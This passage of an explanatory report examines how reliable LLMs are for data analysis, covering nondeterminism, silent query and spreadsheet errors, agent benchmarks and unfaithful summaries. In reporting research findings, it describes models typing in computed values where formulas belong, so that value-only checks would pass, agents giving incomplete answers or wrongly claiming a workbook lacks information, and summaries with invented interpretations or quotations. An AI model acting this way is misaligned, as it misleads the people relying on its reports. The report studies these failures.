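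There is good evidence that training rewards affect how readily a model guesses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. The model went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2 percent of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

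It is less certain that benchmarks are the main cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. If so, changing how benchmarks are scored would remove only part of the incentive. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its score, so a developer can evidently accept a lower score. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, which limits how much a test with explicit penalties can show about everyday use.

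The argument also applies better to missing data than to bad arithmetic. A model could learn to flag that it lacks last quarter's orders, but it may have much less information for detecting a dropped carry. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Qwen3-4B's wrong digits from its right ones. It scored 82.41 percent on a balanced set, the lowest score of any signal they tried to read, and they found no sharp internal boundary between right and wrong digits.

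### Excel's COPILOT function

Microsoft's COPILOT function for Excel, which returned 15 when a user asked it to sum no numbers, put answers written directly by a language model into spreadsheet cells. It ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Microsoft recommended native formulas for exact work and advised against using the function's output in financial reporting or legal documents. It also warned that a result could change on recalculation even if the inputs stayed the same. To prevent this, it suggested pasting the result as a fixed value, though doing so deletes the prompt behind it.

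Microsoft withdrew the =COPILOT function from Excel on 14 September 2026, while it was still in preview. The company had notified administrators on 13 August in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026). It said it was withdrawing the function to streamline Copilot in Excel, where users can still make similar requests in a side pane. The notice doesn't mention accuracy or otherwise suggest that wrong figures led to the decision.

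Old workbooks keep the last result the function returned in each cell. According to Microsoft, recalculating a cell replaces that result with a #NAME? error, so a colleague who tries to reproduce the figure may lose it.

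## Why the same request can return different results

Excel's COPILOT function and other LLM products can return different results when the same model receives the same request more than once. This run-to-run variation has several causes, one of which is deliberate.

### Sampling and temperature

The probabilities for the next token come from scores that the network gives to all possible tokens. Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and the temperature setting, T, determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

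pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all possible tokens.

Suppose the customer has returned order C, the request doesn't mention returns, and the reply so far is "The average order value is". For simplicity, assume the next token can only be "100", with a score of 2, or "75", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "100" is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73 percent, so roughly one run in four gives 75.

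| Temperature | Probability of "100" | Probability of "75" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The temperature formula doesn't work at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). This removes the random draw but doesn't make the answer right. If the average should exclude the returned order, greedy decoding gives the wrong result every time.

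Users can't always choose the temperature. AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, about an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, tells customers to set the temperature to 1 or leave it unset. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message with the same restriction for GPT-5-mini. People who run a model themselves can instead fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, to get the same random draws each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed affects only sampling and doesn't remove numerical causes of variation.

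### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, even though it should give identical ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, and the model presumably scored them almost equally.

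The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Differences inside an LLM are usually far smaller and don't change which token scores highest. However, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a tiny difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates, and the rest of the text may then diverge. If the scores for "100" and "75" were 2.0001 and 2.0000, rounding alone might change which number the model reports as an average.

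Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation between runs to batching. A server handles requests from several users together, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes the order of addition. An analyst's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, which suggests that this explanation is at least incomplete.

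*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also change greedy output. In models that write out their reasoning, a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their subnetworks. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of subnetworks for one user's tokens can also depend on other people's requests in the same batch.

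In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, on the serving software SGLang and changed only the load. The final answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5 percent. Some of those changes may have been from wrong to right, so 2.5 percent is not an error rate, but it would still be a lot of variation for a ledger.

### What engineers have fixed since 2025

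Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix, which uses kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The kernels were also slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model.

Other developers have since made the remedy faster and easier to use. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang team built the kernels into its software, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 34 percent, compared with about 62 percent originally. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes checking tokens after the model generates them and redoing those that fail, which limits most of the extra computation to requests that need identical output.

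The slowdown can be much greater for large models spread over several GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that the existing deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as usual. Their own system, released in November 2026, keeps most of the fast kernels and holds constant only the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard serving.

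The numerical problem now has a workable solution, but users don't get it automatically. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta, and whoever operates the server has to switch it on. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider to do so. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and running its model with very little slowdown, so providers can do this at scale. Exact repetition also requires the model, software and hardware to stay the same, as *DiFR* notes.

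### Model updates

Providers regularly replace the model itself, which no kernel can prevent. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with two weeks' notice. OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' outputs on representative requests before switching. For a monthly report, that means rerunning earlier months to see whether published figures would change.

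Research on LLMs also becomes hard to repeat when providers retire the models. In June 2026, four researchers at New York University published an experiment on GPT-5.2-Codex, which they call ChatGPT Codex 5.2. GitHub had already scheduled the model's removal from most of its coding tools for 1 June (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex*, 2026). According to Vaughan's *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (2026), OpenAI scheduled its removal from the API for 23 July.

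### Twenty scripts from one prompt

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results can vary when an LLM writes a whole statistical analysis. It used a contest that the American Causal Inference Conference held in 2016. Entrants estimated how much a treatment had changed an outcome among those who received it, using data in which the treatment was not randomly assigned. Each team wrote one script, which the organisers ran on 7,700 datasets the team had not seen. The 58 background variables came from a real study, but the organisers simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect in every dataset.

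Perrett and colleagues gave the contest instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 20 times and ran each resulting script on all 7,700 datasets. They compared the scripts with the human entries mainly by root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of an error:

RMSE = √[ (1/7,700) Σᵢ ((estimateᵢ − true effectᵢ)/σᵢ)² ]

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the outcome in dataset i, which puts all the datasets on one scale. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If a script is off by 0.1 in two datasets and by 1 in a third, its average error is 0.4 but its RMSE is 0.58.

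Three of the 20 scripts crashed. Five others ran but had extreme root-mean-square errors of about 3; 1,160; 2,573; 112 billion; and 219 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians usually regard an effect of 0.8 standard deviations as large. Eight scripts matched middle-ranking human entries. The other four did worse than those eight but avoided extreme errors. No script did as well as the best human entries, and nearly all gave 95 percent uncertainty intervals that contained the true effect less than 95 percent of the time.

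The prompt was the same each time, so whether the user got a respectable analysis depended largely on which method the model happened to use. All eight of the better scripts used grf, an existing software package for causal forests. The others built a weighting method from scratch, often incorrectly. Some, for instance, used the wrong formula to weight people who had not received the treatment.

The largest RMSEs may come from very few datasets. Perrett and colleagues also report bias, the average signed error. If a script failed on only one of 7,700 datasets, its RMSE would be about 88 times its bias (the square root of 7,700). For the script with the largest RMSE, the ratio is 83, so one or two datasets probably produced almost all of the error. An analyst who tried that script on a handful of datasets could easily have missed the problem. The script with an RMSE of about 3 had a bias of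 −2.8, so its estimates must have been too low by a similar amount in most datasets.

Perrett and colleagues conclude that the model was much less consistent than human experts, whose RMSEs had a standard deviation of only 0.029. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the human entries came from teams that chose to compete and could test their code on their own data before submitting it. The LLM scripts went into the comparison as written, including three whose faults a single trial run on suitable data might have exposed. Perrett and colleagues reply that better prompting would reflect the expertise of the person writing the prompt. That is partly right, but running a script before handing it over takes little expertise, and current agents do it routinely.

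Testing one model on one task can show that variation of this size happens, even on a well-specified problem with a known answer, but not how common it is. Eight of 20 scripts crashed or had extreme errors, which is consistent with a true rate of about 22 to 61 percent for that model and prompt. The rate could be far lower for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. It could also be lower for routine work, since estimating a causal effect in unseen data is much harder than averaging orders.

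### Reliability over repeated runs

A fairly reliable model can still have a high chance of making at least one error when it repeats a task. Suppose an LLM writes a sales analysis from scratch each month and has a 95 percent chance of getting it right each time. If errors in different months are independent, the chance that all twelve analyses are right is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent.

The analyst could run each month's request three times and use the answer that at least two runs agree on. With p as the chance that one run is right, the chance that at least two are right is

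p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which comes to 99.3 percent when p is 0.95. The chance of twelve correct months rises to 92 percent.

This works only if the runs make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 4 percent of months something in the request, such as a missing instruction about returned orders, leads all three runs to the same wrong answer, and that the other errors are independent. Each run is still right 95 percent of the time, but the majority is now right only 96 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all twelve months right is 61 percent.

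The 20 scripts suggest that shared mistakes are common. All three crashes came from the same kind of bug, which was trying to make predictions for categories missing from the training data. Perrett and colleagues also flagged seven scripts for relying on linear models although the instructions warned of nonlinear relationships. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues had models answer factual questions twice, some wrong answers appeared both times. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

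### What saving the code fixes

The main answer to worries about run-to-run variation is to save the script the LLM writes and rerun it each month. Ordinary software will normally return the same result from the same data, so variation enters only when the LLM writes the analysis. If the monthly data keep the same structure, the chance of a correct year in the example rises from 54 to 95 percent, and the analyst has one script to check instead of twelve. The script also keeps working after the provider retires the model. Perrett and colleagues printed all 20 of their scripts, so other researchers can still run them.

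Reusing a saved script works well for most recurring calculations, but any mistake in the script is repeated every month. If a fresh analysis is wrong in April, its result may look odd beside a correct one from March, while a script that wrongly includes returned orders every time produces a consistent series of wrong averages.

Some saved scripts don't reproduce their results exactly either. Causal forests sample the data at random, and five of the eight causal-forest scripts set no seed, so their estimates can shift slightly between runs. A software package update can also change a result. New data can cause larger problems. A script that worked in March may crash in April because a new product category has appeared, much as the three failed scripts did.

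Saving code doesn't help with output that the LLM writes directly from text, such as a summary or an investment recommendation. An analyst who saved one of the eight better scripts would also have no reason to suspect that the same prompt could produce an error of 219 billion standard deviations. Comparing the results of several scripts before saving one would reveal this, but the analyst would then have to choose between them, and some may differ because they use different but equally defensible analyses.

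## Code, queries and spreadsheets that run but give the wrong answer

A saved script that averages the wrong rows still returns a normal-looking number, so the error is easier to miss than a crash, which someone has to fix.

### How a join turns 100 into 116.67

Suppose the company keeps its orders in one table and the products within each order, the line items, in another. Order A has two line items, order B has one and order C has three. An analyst asks an LLM for the average order value, and the LLM writes this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

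```sql
SELECT AVG(o.value)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_lines AS l ON l.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The JOIN pairs each order with each of its line items, so the 100 appears twice, the 50 once and the 150 three times. The database adds up the six rows to get 700, divides by six and returns 116.67. The query is valid SQL, so it produces no error message, but it averages over line items when the analyst asked about orders.

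If order i has the value vᵢ and nᵢ line items, the query computes Σnᵢvᵢ / Σnᵢ. This differs from the true average by

Cov(n, v) / n̄

where Cov(n, v) is the covariance between the number of items and the order value, and n̄ is the average number of items per order. Here that is 33.33 / 2, or 16.67. If every order had the same number of items, the covariance would be zero and the average would be right, although a total from the same join would still be too high. Larger orders tend to have more items, so in practice the mistake usually biases the average upwards.

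The question doesn't involve line items at all, so the correct query leaves them out:

```sql
SELECT AVG(value) FROM orders;
```

If the analyst wants only the orders that include a lamp, the query does need the line items, but it can look them up without repeating any order:

```sql
SELECT AVG(o.value)
FROM orders AS o
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM order_lines AS l
              WHERE l.order_id = o.order_id
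                AND l.product = 'lamp');
```

Two tempting fixes to the original query can give the wrong average. AVG(DISTINCT o.value) returns 100, but only because the three orders happen to have different values. If order B were also worth 150, the function would return 125 instead of 133.33. Dividing the sum by the number of distinct orders corrects the denominator but not the numerator, and gives 233.33.

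In databases, a table's grain is what each row represents. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system for checking database queries written by LLMs, and gives a similar example of a grain error from car servicing, in which a query counts each line on a repair order as a separate order.

### Types of silent error

Double counting is only one way working code can return a wrong figure. The table applies six common types of error to the three orders.

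| Error | What happens | Average returned | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated rows | A join repeats each order once per line item | 116.67 | 100 |
| Wrong filter or date | The query stops at the start of 31 March and misses order C, placed that afternoon | 75 | 100 |
| Misread column | The value column includes a delivery charge of 10, but the request was for goods only | 100 | 90 |
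| Mishandled missing value | The file lacks order B's value, and the program reads the blank as 0 | 83.33 | 100 |
| Unit mismatch | Order C is in dollars and worth 135 euros, while the others are in euros | 100 | 95 |
| Fixed number | Someone corrects order C to 180, but the average in the sheet is a typed 100 | 100 | 110 |

The first four often come from not knowing how the organisation records its data. In Pillai's example of a filter error, a query meant to return only the service revenue that customers paid also includes warranty and internal work. A newcomer couldn't tell from the name of a revenue column that these should be excluded.

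A formula that covers a fixed range can become outdated, much as a typed number can. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, gives the example of a sheet that totals the sales of three representatives. Someone adds a fourth, with sales of $6,700, but the formula still stops at the third row, so the total is $6,700 too low.

### Questions about a single table

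How often current models make such errors depends a good deal on the task. *SleuthBench* tests one of the simpler settings, in which an agent can use Python to examine a single table of 1,000 rows. It uses public tables with a known pattern planted in each, so an agent cannot answer just by remembering the original data. A separate program confirmed that the pattern was detectable, and another computed the reference answer.

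Some questions concern data quality, such as which label in a column really means "missing". Others concern how the variables affect an outcome, such as which one has an effect that rises and then falls, and where it peaks. Six models answered 140 questions each, with these percentages correct:

| Model | Data quality | Effects of variables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 51.6 |
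| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6 | 18.8 |

The scores on data-quality questions probably overstate how well models would do in ordinary work. In many of the questions, the model is told that the table has a problem and asked to find it, whereas an analyst who asks for an average seldom mentions that some missing values are recorded as placeholders.

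The wording of the questions also affected accuracy. Each question came in a technical version, which often named the statistical pattern to look for, and a business version, which described a practical concern. On questions about the effects of variables, the models together got 51.0 percent of the technical versions right and 32.8 percent of the business versions, although the tables and correct answers were the same. People who know the statistical term for what they want are therefore likely to get better answers, and they are also best able to notice a bad one.

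### Questions about whole workbooks

Office workbooks are harder to read than a single table. A figure may depend on another worksheet, a cell's colour may mark a record as invalid, and a filter may hide a row that matters. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested how well agents handle such workbooks. They work at Surge AI, which sells data for training and evaluating AI models.

Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests as they would to a colleague, each about one complete Excel or CSV file. The files contain about 2.18 million filled cells in total. Agents made five attempts at each task, with up to an hour per attempt and access to Python and spreadsheet software. Another model, which could open the file to verify claims, marked each answer against an expert's checklist averaging about 11 criteria. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. More than half of the checklists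 required a complete list of items with nothing extra.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 20 set-ups on the launch leaderboard of 30 September 2026, passing 38.3 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1 percent, while the median was 19.3 percent. Because there are only 70 tasks, Argon's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, and a different set of tasks could change the order of the leaders. Progress has been fast, with Argon scoring 28 points above the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since the leaderboard opened.

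These figures don't estimate how often everyday requests fail, because the professionals deliberately made the tasks hard by starting from work that leading models had already failed at. The marking is also strict. If a model had an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, it would meet all of them only 40 percent of the time.

Strict marking suits this kind of work because an incomplete list can mislead as badly as a wrong number. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to list the codes of all the form fields that identify housebound patients. It gave three codes, each with the right value, but left out five others in the same file. Anyone who spot-checked the answer would have found every entry correct. In a second task, Muse Spark 1.3 found six of the nine relevant rental agreements. It missed the three that qualified only through a break clause. These were on another worksheet,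 and a filter hid one of them.

GPT-6 Astra also recommended two products as ready and wrote that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another worksheet identified who was handling it and showed that only one of the products was cleared. A claim that something is missing from a file is especially hard to check because the reader has to search the whole file.

The way agents use code to read workbooks may contribute to some of these failures. Agents often load a workbook into a data frame, Python's usual format for tables, which keeps the cell values but drops comments, colours and drawings. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depended on layout or formatting. Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python could have listed every worksheet, comment, filter and image, so the agents had the means to find most of what they missed.

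### Building and repairing spreadsheets

Agents can also build or edit a workbook, where small errors have more chances to accumulate. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) contains 321 business tasks, which on average require changes to 594 cells in a workbook of about 12 worksheets. It scores most tasks on both the share of required cell changes that are correct and whether every cell in the finished workbook is right.

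On the benchmark's financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90 percent of the cells right but only 34 percent of complete workbooks. An accountant who needs the whole model to balance would care more about the workbook score, though strict matching can penalise a valid alternative solution. Opus 4.6's overall accuracy of 34.89 percent was the highest of the eight language models tested. The benchmark dates from June 2026 and newer models have replaced its leaders, so these figures are not current error rates.

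In 100 of the tasks, the model had to repair a workbook in which finance professionals had planted errors, without being told what kind they were or where to look. Opus 4.6 restored half of the affected cells and completely repaired 12 percent of the workbooks. The table below shows the share of cells it restored for some types of error.

| Planted error | Cells restored by Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|
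| Wrong sign | 86.6 |
| Mixed units | 45.0 |
| Double counting | 40.3 |
| Constants typed into formulas | 39.5 |
| Average over the wrong range | 27.3 |
| Visible error messages, such as #REF! | 18.4 |

GPT-5.2 did better on double counting, at 56.6 percent, but much worse on sign errors. Oddly, Opus 4.6 did worst on errors that display a message, such as #REF!. These are easier to notice than silent errors but not necessarily easier to fix, because the cause may be several worksheets away and the model still has to work out the correct formula.

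In another task, Opus 4.6 had to fill in the blanks of a banking model. It used textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding, but pointed them at the wrong rows, and only 4.1 percent of the cells were correct. The errors evidently came from misreading the workbook's layout rather than from a lack of financial knowledge.

Yen and colleagues set a broader test, in which agents build a financial workbook from scratch. The tasks came from modelling competitions and a training course. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each workbook for accuracy, formulas and formatting, and its marks matched experts' on 92 percent of 408 points. Claude Code running Fable 5 had the highest average on tasks classed as easy, at 92.4 out of 100, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest on those classed as medium-hard, at 72.6. These scores are a weighted mix of criteria, not the percentage of workbooks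 that were correct.

One striking weakness was a tendency to type in values where formulas belonged. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in. Such values were usually correct, so a test that compared only the numbers would have passed them. But a manager who changed the assumed growth rate in such a spreadsheet from 5 to 3 percent would still see the old results and might conclude that growth made no difference.

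Yen and colleagues also found that the software around a model affects the results. With the same underlying model, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agents did much better than the researchers' set-up. But the two companies' Excel add-ins produced worse spreadsheets than Claude's web version, partly because they entered more fixed values.

### Questions to a database

Most companies keep their larger datasets in databases, and recent test results for database queries are harder to find. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) has 550 questions designed to test for queries that run but return the wrong result. GPT-4o answered 79.8, 60.3 and 57.2 percent of questions correctly on the benchmark's three tiers. That model dates from 2024, so the scores may be a poor guide to current models.

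These results do show how unstable a small test can be. An earlier pilot with 142 questions gave scores of 75.6, 80.4 and 95.8 percent for the same tiers. The third-tier score, based on 48 questions, fell by nearly 39 points on the full benchmark. An organisation that tests a product on a few dozen of its own questions could be misled just as easily.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how well the models work on company databases, which tend to have more obscure columns and more unwritten rules. Pillai cites BEAVER, a benchmark built from private company databases. Models that excelled on public tests performed poorly on it.

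### Few inventions, many errors

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found very little hallucination in data analysis, which may seem to conflict with these results. Its test, DDR-Bench, gave agents a database and told them to explore the records of a patient, a company or a wearer of fitness sensors, without giving them a question to answer. The agents decided what to look for and when to stop. The researchers then took 2,058 facts from surveys and related text, such as doctors' notes, and counted how many the agents' findings supported. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 47.73 percent.

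One study checked 1,850 findings from ten models to measure hallucination. In its table, the average rates run from 0.61 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69 percent for Qwen3-Next, and MiniMax-M2 reached 9.09 percent in one database. These rates are low, but they contradict the paper's text, which gives a rate of zero for most models and below 5 percent for the rest.

They are low partly because the researchers counted a finding as a hallucination only if it was true but the agent could not have derived it from the data it had seen. The definition was meant to detect models that recalled facts from training instead of analysing the database, which would have inflated their scores. The unsupported claim that the average order value is "up from 90 last quarter" would count only if last quarter's average really was 90. No false finding counts, so the 116.67 would not either.

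In one of the cases they did count, the hallucination started with an ordinary query error. Some agents limited the number of rows a query returned, so they saw only part of a patient's medication list. They then filled in other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition.

Even under a broader definition, invented figures would probably be uncommon in this kind of work, because an agent that runs code can report the number its code returns. Most opportunities for error come earlier, when the agent chooses the tables, columns and rows. An analyst who worries mainly about hallucination may therefore check that the figure matches the program's output but miss a wrong join.

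Liu, Yu and colleagues also examined 206 cases in which an agent's findings did not properly support a fact on the checklist. They attributed 58 percent to too little exploration, such as stopping early or never opening the relevant table. The others included unsupported claims about causes and downward trends misread as upward ones. The low scores on DDR-Bench therefore reflect omissions more than false statements. When the researchers turned the checklist into direct questions, Qwen3-Next's average rose from about 30 to 43 percent, so part of the difficulty was knowing what to look for.

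### Written definitions

Many silent errors happen because the model lacks a fact that everyone in the department knows. The simplest remedy is to write that fact beside the data, for example that the value column includes delivery or that a blank means unknown. This plausibly helps, and Mathematica's evaluation found that every model did worse when variables were poorly labelled. However, there is less evidence on column notes alone than on fuller sets of definitions.

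A semantic layer goes further by defining a company's metrics in one place, along with the approved table joins and the filters each metric needs. It might define average order value as the total value of completed orders, excluding returns, divided by the number of those orders. Every query would then treat the returned order C the same way.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 99 questions about a retail database. Each model answered the questions once with only the database's structure and once with a document of definitions as well. The document, only about 650 words (4 kilobytes), raised each model's accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant.

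The study's code is in the GitHub account of Cube, which sells semantic-layer software and so has an obvious interest in the result. The direction of the effect is still believable, because a model that isn't given a definition of revenue can only guess whether it includes returns.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that providing definitions matters more than choosing the best model. According to Pillai's account of the paper, the three models were statistically indistinguishable once they had the document. But a test with 99 questions can easily miss a difference of several points, and all three models were already strong. Pillai tested a wider range of models, including an open-weight one, and found that accuracy still depended on the model's ability.

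### Automated tests and known totals

A model can read a definition and still not follow it, so GROUND checks each query before the database runs it. One check rejects tables and columns that don't exist, and others compare the metric's formula, the joins and the filters with the approved definitions. A grain check requires queries about orders to count distinct order numbers instead of rows. If a query fails a check, the model gets a list of the violations and can revise the query up to three times or decline to answer.

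Pillai, an engineer at Cox Automotive, compared GROUND with three simpler systems on 100 questions about invented car-dealership data, using the same underlying model for all four. Only GROUND had no measured violations in any of six categories. It used about five times as many tokens as a system given only the database structure and took 1.3 times as long. That overhead is modest for a monthly report but perhaps not for a busy dashboard.

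GROUND's clean record is less impressive than it sounds, because Pillai scored the systems with the same checks that GROUND had to pass before running a query. Another comparison was unfair because a system with definitions but no checks broke the rules about which rows a user may see in 35 to 47 percent of questions, but nobody had given it those rules. Pillai did repeat the test on US vehicle-safety data, with answers written by hand, and found the same pattern. Even so, automated checks enforce only the rules that someone has written. GROUND's models still sometimes answered when a metric had no definition, because recognising that case took judgement.

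Calculating standard statistics in advance can also help. When *SleuthBench* gave agents ready-made summaries and charts of each variable's effect, accuracy on questions about these effects rose from 41.9 to 68.0 percent. Data-quality scores barely moved, from 83.8 to 84.0 percent. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained only about six points on the effects questions, which suggests that such aids will matter less as models improve.

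An analyst can apply a few tests without any special system. The query for the average order value can also return the number of rows and their total:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(o.value), AVG(o.value)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_lines AS l ON l.order_id = o.order_id;
```

This returns a count of 6, a total of 700 and an average of 116.67. The company has only three orders, and its ledger shows a total of 300, so anyone who checks the count or the total can see the mistake. Someone who looks only at the average could miss it, because 116.67 is a reasonable order value.

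Reconciliation, comparing a result with a total known from elsewhere, would catch most of the errors in the table of six types. The missing order C would lower the total to 150, and the blank read as zero would make it 250. The delivery charges and mixed currencies would also show up if the ledger recorded only goods and used a single currency. Reconciliation would not catch the typed-in average, because after the correction to order C the sheet's total and the ledger would both be 330 while the average stayed at 100. None of these benchmarks measures how many errors reconciliation catches in practice. It also requires a trustworthy total, which exists for last month's sales but seldom for a new question.

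A wrong formula can also produce the right figure by coincidence. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, Claude's web version had to add up four quarters of a company's results but chose a range that was off by one. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer still matched the expected one, so comparing the two numbers would not have revealed the mistake. The judge caught it because it had the formulas as well as the result.

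## Summaries and quotations that depart from the source

A reader can use a spreadsheet formula to trace a total back to its cells, but usually can't trace a summary's statements back to the source in the same way. To check whether the summary is faithful, the reader has to go back to the document it was supposed to replace.

### How a summary goes wrong

An LLM generates a summary token by token, like any other reply, and nothing in this process ties each sentence in the summary to a sentence in the document. For long documents, some products first search for passages that seem relevant and give the model only those, so the summary can't include anything the search missed.

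Suppose the company with the three orders interviews a customer, who says, "Your delivery is the slowest I've used. The lamp took 12 days. I'd order again, but only if you fix that." A summary could depart from this in at least four ways.

| Departure | What the summary says |
|---|---|
| Omission | The customer complained about slow delivery. |
| Lost qualifier | The customer would order again. |
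| Opinion turned into fact | The company delivers more slowly than its competitors. |
| Changed figure | The lamp took 21 days to arrive. |

The changed figure is the easiest to catch because a reader can search the transcript for "21". The lost qualifier is harder to catch because almost every word of that summary appears in the transcript.

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is an error only if the missing part would have changed the reader's mind. It often takes an expert to notice such an error. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question an LLM system about papers the scientists had written, for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. One asked how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer correctly reported that eight of 185 microphones had needed replacing, but it left out the main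 test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. The scientist called the answer "accurate but incomplete" and noticed that it got the sequence of tests wrong. A model developer who reviewed the same answer noticed that it lacked detail but not that the sequence was wrong.

Changing a single word can mislead. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, includes an answer in which Gemini said a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them. In another answer, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested he lacked "preparation".

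### Opinions that turn into facts

Reporters often need an overview of more documents than they can read. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested whether LLMs can provide one, using 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. The researchers asked three tools the same five questions, which ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for the arguments in one court case, with testimony and page numbers. Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

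The tests took place in July and August 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-5 and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's NotebookLM retrieves passages from the user's documents and cites them. One of the researchers checked every sentence of the 40 responses.

| Tool | Responses | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) |

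Overall, 30 percent of responses contained a hallucination, and those that did usually contained more than one. The paper's results section appears to swap the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but this doesn't change the rate, which is 40 percent for both.

Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support, while wrong names and numbers were rare. For example, the tools described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated this. They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, was presented as fact. In one of the five errors the researchers classed as alarming, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited. Several of the hallucinations contained made-up quotations, so Hagar and colleagues go a little too far when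 they conclude that models invent interpretations and not facts.
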